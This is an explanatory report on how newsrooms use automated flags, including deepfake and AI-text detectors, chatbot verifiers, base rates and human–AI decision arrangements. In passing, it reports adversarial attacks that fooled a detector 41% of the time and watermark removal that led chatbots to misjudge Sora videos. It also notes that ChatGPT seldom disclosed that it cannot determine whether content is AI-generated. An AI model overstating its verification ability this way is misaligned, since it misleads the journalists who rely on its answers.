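# Automated flagging and editorial judgement in newsroom verification

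## What automated flags do and what editors decide

In automated flagging, newsrooms use software to mark material that may need checking before journalists publish it, or while a programme is on air. These flags can be scores, labels or alerts. The software might flag a photograph that an AI system may have generated, or a doubtful statistic in a politician's speech. NewscastStudio's *AP launches AP Verify to support digital content authentication in newsrooms* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, launched a dashboard that puts many such tools on one screen. Brooker's *AP launches verification dashboard for publishers to meet ‘demand for authenticity’* says AP's own journalists had already used it for a year. Aimee Rinehart, a senior product manager at AP, told Brooker that the tools sometimes raise "false flags" and that AP would never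 advise publishing on their output alone.

That advice raises the questions of whether flags make published news more accurate and whether editors still make the decisions once they receive flags.

### How a newsroom checks an item

Much of the material that needs checking comes from outsiders, such as a passer-by with a phone. The Verification Handbook's *Verifying User-Generated Content* says journalists should establish whether it is the original, who uploaded it, and when and where it was made.

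Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* describes how the news agency verified a video of a mudslide in Ishikawa, Japan. The United States Geological Survey had confirmed a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in the prefecture on January 1. Reuters staff reached the person who filmed the video and obtained the original file, whose metadata (the data that a device stores with a recording) included coordinates. Anyone can alter metadata, so the team also checked the video against outside sources. They matched the buildings, trees, fencing and hills in the picture with Google Street View, and a satellite image from the next day showed the mudslide at the coordinates in the metadata.

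In a guide republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the open-source researcher Henk van Ess suggests asking whether the weather and shadows fit the claimed time, whether people move naturally, and whether the footage fits a story a little too conveniently. When an image shows no telltale signs, Loreben Tuquero, a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, consults academics who develop detection methods.

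Someone then has to approve the item. *Creating a Verification Workflow*, Silverman's older account of AP's practice, describes two independent tracks. Staff on one track found the original source and asked permission to use the footage, while staff on the other checked that the source's account of it was true. The staff member closest to the story by location or expertise checked the content, and a wider group then reviewed it. At that review, Fergus Bell, who designed the process, once stopped a video said to show a helicopter going down in Ukraine because he recognised it as an edited clip from Syria. Bell also wanted everyone to know in advance who would give the final sign-off. In many newsrooms that person is the editor of a programme, section or article. *Amateur Footage*, the Tow Center's study of how news organisations use such material, found that the choice is very rarely a simple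 matter of true or false.

### Authentication and verification

Journalists often use "verification" for all of this work. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), distinguishes three mechanisms that are often grouped together as fact-checking: authentication, verification and transparency. Authentication establishes where an item came from and whether anyone altered it. Verification establishes whether what an item shows or a claim says is true. Transparency means showing the audience how journalists did the work and what interests lie behind it. The report illustrates the difference between authentication and verification with a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school. An investigator can do extensive work to prove that the photograph is real and still not know whether the object is part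 of an Iranian missile, or whether it fell at that school on the day in question.

The photograph comes from a New York Times story by the photographer Avishag Shaar-Yashuv. The version reprinted in *A missile fragment in a schoolyard* (Shaar-Yashuv, 2026) places the school in Peduel, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. A teaching assistant there received an image of the fragment by text message and took it for an AI fake. Her daughter, a pupil at the school, recognised the site at once. Neither of them could have identified the weapon. The story relies on Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert, who recognised the remains of a Ghadr or Emad, both Iranian ballistic missiles. Testing the image file for traces of AI could not have identified the place or the weapon.

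Good footage also may not fully support a claim that journalists want to make. According to GIJN, journalists at the Minnesota Star Tribune analysed bystander videos of a federal officer killing Renee Good in Minneapolis. They wanted to report that the officer had left the scene, and could follow him from clip to clip by his haircut, but they left the claim out because they lost sight of him for a few frames.

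In the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, James Harkin of the Centre for Investigative Journalism uses "verification" to mean finding out whether an image is fake, which is "authentication" in the Princeton sense.

Some newsrooms try to authenticate material at the moment of capture, using provenance records. The leading open standard, C2PA, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and various newsrooms support. A compatible camera attaches a cryptographic record, the manifest, to each file, and later edits update the manifest or add another. In principle, this creates an unbroken chain from the camera to the reader's screen. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose software for importing photographs stripped the manifests until staff persuaded the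 vendor to fix the problem. Its publishing system still did not support C2PA in July 2026, so photographs lost their manifests before publication and readers had to trust the newsroom's account of the chain of custody. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, add that photographers in hostile places deliberately carry cameras without the standard, because the metadata could help someone track them. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of fakery. An intact manifest would authenticate the picture of the missile fragment but would not identify the missile.

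### Four kinds of flag

A synthetic-media detector estimates whether AI made or altered an image, video or recording. Some detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave behind. Others look for a watermark, a hidden signal that a generator embeds, such as Google's SynthID, which marks the output of Google's own AI tools. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that one of those tools was used, but its absence doesn't rule out other generators. Neither method checks whether a caption is accurate. NewscastStudio reports that AP staff used AP Verify to debunk a mislabelled video from a soccer match. Even a perfect detector would not have flagged such a video if a real camera had filmed it.

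An AI-text detector, such as the GPTZero detector included in AP Verify, estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A flag gives an editor a reason to ask the contributor how it was written, but it does not show whether the text's facts are correct, because people and models can both write accurate or false press releases.

Claim detection picks out sentences in speech or text that state something checkable, such as "Unemployment has halved since 2020", rather than ones like "our best days lie ahead". Claim matching then looks for a published fact-check of the same statement. Any verdict comes from the people who wrote that fact-check, and the match can mislead when the new statement uses nearly the same words about a different year or country.

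The fourth kind of flag comes from a language model that receives a claim, sometimes with search results or documents, and returns a verdict such as "true", "false" or "unsupported". This verdict addresses the question of verification directly, so it is more useful than an estimate of whether a picture is synthetic, and it comes closest to the editor's own job. A journalist who wants to check the verdict has to go back to the evidence, because the model can choose poor sources, misread good ones, or give fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

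Princeton CITP advises newsrooms against treating any tool as a classifier of "real" and "fake". Its *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) describes tools as parts of a workflow that add confidence when used together.

### One video from arrival to decision

Suppose a viewer sends a regional broadcaster a forty-second clip of a bridge collapsing in a flood, with the name of a town and the words "this morning". The broadcaster's software runs the clip through a synthetic-media detector, which returns a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely synthetic. The software flags any clip that scores above a set threshold, so it would flag this one if the threshold were 0.5 but not if it were 0.7. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine footage. Whoever sets it, the vendor or the newsroom, is therefore deciding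 whether it is worse to miss a fake or to flag genuine footage.

The producer's score of 0.62 need not mean a 62% chance that the clip is fake. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) points out that a result such as "70 percent human" gives a reporter very little idea of which parts of an image someone altered, or whether the alteration changed its meaning. To interpret the result properly, a reporter needs to know what data the developers trained the detector on and when they last updated it. Journalists at the workshop behind the Princeton report complained that they could not explain a 70% rating to their audiences, and wanted a plain answer about whether an image was authentic. Their wish is understandable, but a yes-or-no flag only hides the difficulty, since clips scoring 0.51 and 0.99 then look the same.

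The producer then asks the viewer for the original file, searches for earlier copies, compares the bridge with street-level pictures and rings the local authority. A second detector may help, or it may give a conflicting result. When pictures of the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro spread in January 2026, CBS News ran one of them through two detection tools, got inconsistent results and could not confirm that the picture was legitimate.

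The editor can then run the clip, run it with a caveat, wait, or drop it, even if doubts remain. The New York Times published a photograph that President Trump had posted of Maduro in handcuffs aboard a US warship, although it could not fully verify the picture. Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, told readers that the picture was newsworthy enough to print with the appropriate context, according to Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet*. She called detection tools vital but wrote that "there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images".

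### Errors by the software and errors by the editor

A false positive is a genuine item that the software flags, and a false negative is a fake that it does not flag. How often each occurs depends heavily on the material. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, found that detectors are highly accurate when a person speaks straight to the camera with clear audio and no background noise, but that most manipulated media online is far messier.

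How much a flag is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming items that really are fake. Take a detector that flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine videos (invented figures, for the arithmetic). If 20 of 1,000 incoming videos are fake, it flags 18 of those and 49 of the 980 genuine ones. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 25 genuine videos, and 95% of the flags are correct. In general, with a base rate *b*, a share *s* of fakes flagged and a share *f* of genuine items flagged, the share of correct flags is

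*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The detector is the same for dubious viral clips and for footage from regular contributors, but an editor who learned to trust it on the viral clips would trust it too much on the contributors' footage.

People add their own errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people using AI advice, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking, is one cause of over-reliance. Under-reliance can come from confidence in one's own ability or from a general dislike of algorithmic advice. For a newsroom that treats a flag as advice to hold an item back, and the absence of a flag as advice to run it, the combinations are these (the genuine videos here also have accurate captions):

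| Video | Software | Editor follows the software | Editor goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | Flag | Rightly holds it back | Publishes a fake: under-reliance |
| Fake | No flag (false negative) | Publishes a fake: over-reliance | Rightly holds it back |
| Genuine | Flag (false positive) | Holds back a true item: over-reliance | Rightly publishes it |
| Genuine | No flag | Rightly publishes it | Holds back a true item: under-reliance |

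Half of the software's possible outputs in the table are wrong, but an editor with good judgement makes the right decision in every row. A detector's error rate alone therefore does not determine how many errors reach the public.

### Accuracy and displacement

Flags improve accuracy if a newsroom publishes fewer false items and wrongly holds back fewer true ones. Both conditions are necessary, because a newsroom could avoid every fake by refusing all outside footage. Wrongly published items are easier to observe than wrongly rejected ones. Brooker reports that a local broadcaster told AP's market researchers it had sometimes run the wrong tornado video and apologised the next day. When an editor rejects a genuine tornado video because of a false positive, usually nobody finds out.

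Displacement means that software effectively determines what a newsroom checks or publishes, whoever formally signs off. It can happen at the end of the process, when an editor approves whatever carries no flag, or much earlier. If a desk receives 400 clips a day and examines only the flagged ones, the flagging threshold determines which clips nobody looks at. AAP FactCheck's *Our Process* describes a partial safeguard. Systems at Meta, the owner of Facebook, highlight posts that may be false, and journalists at the Australian Associated Press's fact-checking unit also search for material with their own tools.

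An editor's signature is poor evidence of whether the editor exercised judgement. So is a low rate of disagreement with the software, which may mean that the tool is good or that the editor has stopped checking its flags. Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about experiments, where people who accept everything from an accurate system will score well while merely complying with it. Better evidence comes from what editors do when the software is wrong.

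A newsroom that obeyed an excellent detector might publish fewer fakes while its editors decided very little, which someone who cares only about errors might accept. Editors who ignored every flag would keep full control but gain nothing from the detector. Most flags, however, address a narrower question than the one an editor faces. No detector score could have settled whether an unverified photograph from a president was worth printing in the Times with a caveat. The publication also remains responsible for taking care over accuracy. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the British press code applies to everything a publisher prints, whatever tools produced it.

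## How accurate the tools are on their own

Vendors usually advertise a detector with one accuracy figure, such as 92% or 99%. That figure depends on which fake and genuine items the vendor tested, and on what had happened to the files beforehand. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of commercial, open-source and general-purpose image detectors, notes that outsiders rarely verify the figures for commercial tools.

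### Training and scoring

To build a synthetic-media detector, developers collect genuine and synthetic examples and label each one. A neural network scores each example between 0 (genuine) and 1 (synthetic), and a training program adjusts the network's weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back from training.

The chip maker NVIDIA has published some of these details for its Synthetic Video Detector, which it released in April 2026 and promoted to newsrooms in July. The detector's model card, *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), lists 1,400 genuine training videos and 1,400 synthetic ones from each of four generators: Pyramid Flow, Open-Sora Plan, Allegro and NVIDIA's own Cosmos. The detector crops each frame to 504 by 504 pixels and scores it. Software then averages the frame scores into one percentage for the clip, according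 to *Nvidia's new Synthetic Video Detector can identify fake AI videos* (Tom's Hardware).

In NVIDIA's own tests, the tool's accuracy was at best 92% on uncompressed video, falling to 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50%. NVIDIA's model card gives 85.64% on an internal set of 4,000 videos. The card also describes a test set that came from the same four generators as the training clips, so a good result on it would be weak evidence of how well the tool detects video from other generators, such as OpenAI's Sora.

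A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error, missing synthetic video and flagging genuine video. The test set on the card has 1,400 synthetic videos per generator but 300 genuine ones, so a program that labelled every clip synthetic would be right at least 82% of the time. NVIDIA describes the detector on its product page as "intentionally biased toward false positives over false negatives". An editor should therefore expect it to flag some genuine footage, but the accuracy figures don't show how much.

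### Compression, cropping and new generators

Some fakes contain visible mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, but generators make fewer of these as they improve. *Seeing What Matters* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025), the research behind NVIDIA's detector, argues that a detector should look instead for the low-level traces a generator's architecture leaves in the image. These traces are often too faint for a viewer to notice.

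Compression discards fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, including traces of manipulation. It also adds patterns that a detector can mistake for signs of manipulation in genuine footage. In NVIDIA's tests, the error rate rose from 8% without compression to 18% at 50% compression. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens the traces further. Cropping leaves the detector less of the picture to judge and may remove the altered part altogether. A clip that reaches a newsroom through two or three social media apps may have undergone all three.

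A generator that was not in the training data can cause a much bigger drop in accuracy, because it may leave different traces from those the detector was trained to find. GIJN notes that a model able to spot AI-generated images may fail on a face-swapped video, and that one trained on politicians may recognise a fake of Volodymyr Zelensky but struggle with one of a journalist who has little footage online.

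In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors and set each threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Each detector typically caught 99.9% of rewrites by the model version it was trained on.

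The researchers also trained detectors only on a vendor's earlier versions, as any real detector would be on the day a new model comes out. These detectors still caught more than 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own text caught 97.4%, so the text was not especially human. Its vocabulary differed a lot from that of Meta's earlier models, and GPT-5 differed from its predecessors in the same way.

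A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. An editor would do better to ask which generators have come out since its last test. Retraining only on new models isn't enough, because old ones stay in use. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

### Free tools and a trained investigator

Many journalists use free tools rather than commercial ones. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six free tools on still images. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience ran the tests.

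Three of the tools are forensic platforms, which produce maps of an image for a person to interpret but give no verdict. In error level analysis, for example, the software resaves a JPEG and shows how much each region changes, because a region pasted in from another file may change differently from its surroundings. An investigator used the maps from these platforms to judge whether each of 100 images was fake, and 63 of them were. The other three tools are AI classifiers that return "real" or "fake" with a confidence score. They were tested on a different set of 150 images, of which 90 were fake. One investigator also judged these 150 images by eye, using only zoom, before seeing any tool's output.

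| Tool | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine images passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic | 83% | 70% | 78% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 84% | 57% | 74% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 87% | 38% | 69% |
| FaceOnLive | AI classifier | 70% | 92% | 79% |
| Bitmind | AI classifier | 52% | 92% | 68% |
| DecopyAI | AI classifier | 48% | 93% | 66% |
| Investigator, by eye | – | 94% | 93% | 94% |

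The forensic platforms caught most fakes but raised many false alarms. With InVID & WeVerify, the investigator wrongly judged 62% of genuine images to be fake. One of these images had a strongly coloured object in the foreground, and several of the platform's analyses marked the same area as suspicious. Forensically flagged repeated architectural patterns in another image as copied and pasted.

The classifiers rarely flagged a genuine image, but they missed many fakes, and the number they missed depended on the generator. DecopyAI detected all ten faces from the image generator StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from another, StarGAN2. None of the three classifiers detected any of the ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars.

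The investigator was no better than the classifiers at recognising genuine images. Its whole advantage came from catching more fakes, often by spotting mismatched eyes, badly drawn teeth or objects floating without support. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83% to 89% of cases, depending on the classifier.

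These results come from one skilled person and 150 images, so they don't show that journalists in general would beat the software. The comparison with the forensic platforms is even weaker, because the investigator's unaided score comes from different images. In the abstract of a later conference version, Rettinger and colleagues say only that the investigator scored higher than every classifier on the same images, and they recommend the tools for early triage rather than as evidence on their own. In a separate test on short videos, *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people also did better than automated detectors. When they called a video fake, they were right about 99% of the time, but they missed nearly three in ten fakes.

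Microsoft's researchers are more optimistic about their own detectors. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) "speculate" that accuracy could be around 95% for files that come from a known generator and that nobody has altered to fool the detector. The HeyGen result is compatible with this estimate, since it may well have involved an unfamiliar generator. Someone who plants a fake in the news also has a reason to alter it. In Microsoft's experiments, attacks designed to fool a detector succeeded 41% of the time, but only 2% after the team trained the detector on examples of such attacks. Young and colleagues also cite research in which fewer than 70% of the flags from off-the-shelf image detectors were correct on difficult test images.

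Commercial tools fall in between. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several on political deepfakes that had circulated, and only two of the image tools were more than 90% accurate. Microsoft's 95% is a reasonable expectation for a well-maintained detector under good conditions, but a newsroom can't assume those conditions when it receives a compressed clip from an unknown source.

### AI-text detectors

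Vendors of AI-text detectors make even stronger claims. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects several, including 99.98% accuracy for Pangram and 99.76% for GPTZero, two leading products.

Recent tests support the vendors' claims about false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno, who work at Japanese research institutions, ran Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts, and it flagged one. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but the paper also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, did about as well, catching 97% and flagging one human text.

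Detectors do worse when a person supplies the content and a model supplies the wording. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the share of rewritten abstracts that Pangram missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the best general-purpose models recognised AI prose in only about four-fifths of texts with human ideas, some of which a model had barely edited. A contributor who gives a chatbot notes and asks for an article produces this kind of text. If the detector doesn't flag it, the editor has learned little about how the contributor wrote it.

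The 97% figures in the study by Desai and colleagues pool labelled news texts with essays, fiction and other kinds of writing. The researchers also ran general-purpose models on 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labelled human, but nobody knows whether people actually wrote them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared older versions of Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. With GPTZero's "mixed" label counted as AI, the two tools gave different results for 118 articles. Only Pangram had flagged 108 of those, so the choice of tool would have affected which reporters editors questioned.

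Accuracy also depends on which labels count as a flag. GPTZero labels texts "AI", "mixed" or "human" and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False positives were very rare for the "AI" label, but about ten times as common when the count included "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results. A newsroom that accuses writers on the basis of a "mixed" label loses much of the reliability the vendor advertises.

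### Chatbots as verifiers

Some people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They made 20 videos of false claims with Sora, removed the visible watermark with a free tool and asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of the answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermark in place, the failure rates were 30%, 7.5% and zero, so the chatbots owed much of their success to detecting the watermark. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers mentioned this in only 2.5% of tests.

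NewsGuard used no genuine videos, so its test could not measure false positives. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) included both genuine and fake videos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 called nearly every clip real, passing more than 99% of the genuine ones but catching only 2.9% to 4.4% of the fakes, depending on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in that test, scored about 63% when genuine and fake clips counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. Chatbots also had difficulty with still images. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six of them caught on average only 50.4% of the faces that Gemini 3 had generated.

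OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better. In text detection, Desai and colleagues measured 55% accuracy on prose for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. New tests are needed to show whether video detection has improved as much.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on claims its staff were already checking. From February 2026, reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their own article. In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Several models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, which was circulating with a false caption, as AI-generated.

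Full Fact did not publish the total number of answers, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Google and OpenAI both objected that the test used a developer channel. OpenAI also objected to prompts that linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files. Google added that the models were outdated, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. But it retried them after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then the published fact-checks could have helped. In Full Fact's own trial, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly after the article appeared, but a newsroom that is first to a story has no such article for the chatbot to find.

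Chatbots seem better at rejecting false stories that are already in circulation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports "surprisingly" good results on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on memory scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reasoning hardly helped, web search helped unevenly, and evidence that people had selected in advance helped more. Choosing evidence is a large part of a fact-checker's work, so a good score with curated evidence does not mean the model can do the whole job.

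### How many flags are right

The share of a tool's flags that are correct in a given newsroom depends on the tool's error rates and on the base rate, which is the proportion of incoming clips that are fake. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine clips. If 20 of 1,000 incoming clips are fake, it catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 genuine clips, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or 16%, are correct. If 300 of the 1,000 are fake, it catches 270 and wrongly flags 70 genuine clips, so 79% of its flags are correct.

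The absence of a flag also becomes less reliable as fakes become more common. With 20 fakes in the batch, two of the 884 unflagged clips are fake, or about one in 440. With 300 fakes, 30 of the 660 unflagged clips are fake, or one in 22. An editor who stops checking unflagged clips therefore takes a far greater risk during a war or an election, when fakes are common, than in an ordinary week.

The same arithmetic applies to the tools that Rettinger and colleagues tested. Sixty percent of the images given to the AI classifiers were fake, and at that base rate at least 90% of each classifier's flags were correct. If only 2% of a newsroom's images were fake and the error rates stayed the same, between 11% and 15% of the classifiers' flags would be correct, as would between 3% and 5% of the forensic platforms' flags. The investigator's verdicts of "fake" would be correct about 22% of the time.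 The base rate affects skilled people too, although they can look for further evidence before they decide.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the batch with 20 fakes, someone who checks the 116 flagged clips will see 18 of the fakes and can leave the other 884 clips for later. Rejecting all 116 would be a mistake, because 98 of them are genuine.

Adding more detectors doesn't necessarily help. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, and counted an abstract as flagged if any one detector flagged it. Together, the detectors caught nearly all AI rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. A newsroom that combined several detectors this way would also get the false positives of each.

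### What a 70% score means

Ideally, 70% of the items that a detector scores at 70% would be fake. Developers call such scores calibrated. A detector's raw scores may not be calibrated, and even calibrated scores are accurate only when the mix of fake and genuine items is similar to the mix used for calibration.

If they used equal numbers of each, an editor can adjust a score *p* to the newsroom's own base rate *b*. The chance that the item is fake is then

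*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)).

By this calculation, an item that scores 70% has a 4.5% chance of being fake if 2% of incoming items are fake, and a 50% chance if 30% are. The calculation assumes that the newsroom's fake and genuine items resemble those in the calibration set, which may not be true if the items come from a new generator or are heavily compressed. Few newsrooms know their base rate precisely, but a rough estimate is enough to show that an item scoring 70% may still be more likely genuine than fake.

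The number also means different things in different tools. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive report how likely an image is to be fake, while Bitmind reports confidence in its own verdict, so 90% from Bitmind can accompany a verdict that the image is real. NVIDIA's percentage is an average over frames, so a clip in which every frame scores 0.7 gets the same result as one where 70% of the frames score 1 and the rest score 0. The second pattern might come from a genuine recording with a long synthetic insert. Rettinger and colleagues found that classifiers often remained confident when they missed a fake.

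The journalists at the Princeton workshop who found a 70% rating hard to explain to audiences also complained that the tools often give no reason for the number. Schellmann and colleagues urge developers to build such tools with reporters and let reporters judge whether the tools are useful.

A score is more useful for comparing items. Within one version of one tool, a clip at 70% resembles the known fakes more than a clip at 40%, so a desk with limited time can check the higher-scoring clip first. Researchers measure this ability to rank with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. In *Fit for Purpose?*, four image tools had an AUC above 90%, but only two gave correct verdicts more than 90% of the time. At least two tools therefore ranked images better than their yes-or-no answers suggested, and a different threshold might have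 improved those answers.

Detection services may withhold scores for security reasons. A forger who can see a detector's score can keep altering a fake until the score falls, so Young and colleagues recommend that these services give even trusted partners only a verdict, without the score. Reporters would get the plain answer many of them want, but the desk could no longer rank items by score.

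## A model of when a person and a flag do better together

Editors often have a view of an item before they receive a flag. When the flag contradicts that view, they have to decide which is mistaken. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, modelled how well people make this decision and compared the usual arrangement with one in which they don't have to make it.

In the usual arrangement, AI-as-advisor, a person sees the software's output and then decides. In the alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the software judge the item separately. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Neither person sees the software's output before judging.

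### The two formulas

The model covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video is fake. Let *h* be the share of items that a person judges correctly alone, and *a* the share that the software judges correctly. When the software contradicts an advised person's judgement, the person follows it at a rate *r* if it is right and at a rate *w* if it is wrong. An ideal user of advice would have *r* = 1 and *w* = 0.

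The accuracy of the advised person is then

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*ar*.

The three terms cover items that both get right, items on which a correct person rejects wrong advice, and items on which a mistaken person accepts correct advice. The accuracy of the tree is

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The formulas differ only in their terms for disagreements, where the tie-breaker's accuracy, *h*, replaces both 1 − *w* and *r*. The tree therefore does better when the tie-breaker settles disagreements more accurately than the person already involved. The tie-breaker has to judge a share of items equal to *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*.

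### A thousand items

Suppose a person is right about 70% of items and the software about 80%. The person follows correct contrary advice 34% of the time and wrong contrary advice 20% of the time, which are the averages that Berger and colleagues estimated from real decisions. Out of 1,000 items, the two arrangements get these right:

| Person alone | Software | Items | Right with AI-as-advisor | Right with the tree |
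|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 112 | 98 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 82 | 168 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 754 | 826 |

The advised person reaches about 75%, which is better than the same person alone but worse than the software alone. The tree reaches about 83%, but it needs a second person for 380 items. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), gives the equivalent formulas for a majority vote of three people. Three people who are each 70% accurate would reach 78% and make 2.42 judgements per item, compared with 1.38 for the tree.

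According to the formula, the tree beats software that is 80% accurate only if people are right more than two-thirds of the time. Even a perfect tie-breaker could not raise the result above 94%, because nobody rechecks the 60 items that the person and the software both got wrong.

### Telling good advice from bad

An advised person can do badly for two reasons, and signal detection theory separates them. Discrimination ability, written *d′*, measures how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice. It is zero for someone who follows both equally often. Response bias, written *c*, measures a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. A positive *c* means that the person tends to stick to their own judgement, and a negative *c* that they tend to give way. The definitions are

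*d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*r*) + *z*(*w*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The person in the example has a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so they are poor at spotting bad advice and also reluctant to take advice of any kind. Without the reluctance but with the same *d′*, they could reach at best about 80% accuracy, by following 93% of correct contrary advice and 85% of wrong contrary advice. That is hardly better than the software alone, and the person would be deciding very little. To match the tree, they would need roughly twice the ability to tell good advice from bad. A newsroom that only urges its editors to trust the detector more is therefore moving towards automation, and can expect about the same accuracy as the detector alone.

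### The reanalysis of ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the model on ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. Four datasets concern medical diagnosis, three concern online reviews and one concerns predicting rearrests. The other two concern deepfake videos and news headlines. For each case, the researchers paired up people who had judged it without advice, placed the software's verdict between their two judgements and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had seen the software's advice.

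The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from almost nothing for judging the tone of beer reviews to 6.6 points for spotting fake hotel reviews. The tree needed a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases. The rate was 42% for deepfakes and 48% for headlines, so a newsroom should expect a rate near the top of that range.

The average combines a large gain with a large loss. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the software was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when the software was wrong. It came out ahead because the software was right 77% of the time. If those two differences held elsewhere, the advantage would disappear once the software was right in fewer than about 53% of cases. A detector can easily do worse than that on fakes from a new generator.

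The gain also depends on skill. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the tree's gain over receiving advice was 8 points for people in the least accurate third and 1.9 points for those in the most accurate third. The tie-breaker's skill made a bigger difference. A tie-breaker from the top third raised the gain to between 5.6 and 17 points, depending on the first person's skill, while one from the bottom third turned it into a small loss. A newsroom that tried the tree should therefore give the disagreements to its best verifier, although that person would have many to settle.

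Explaining the software's answer didn't reliably make AI-as-advisor as accurate as the tree. Across 16 versions of explained advice, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. The tree depends on a tie-breaker who does better than guessing. In the worked example, replacing people who are right 70% of the time with coin-flippers would cut the tree's accuracy to 65%, below the software's 80%.

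### Shared mistakes

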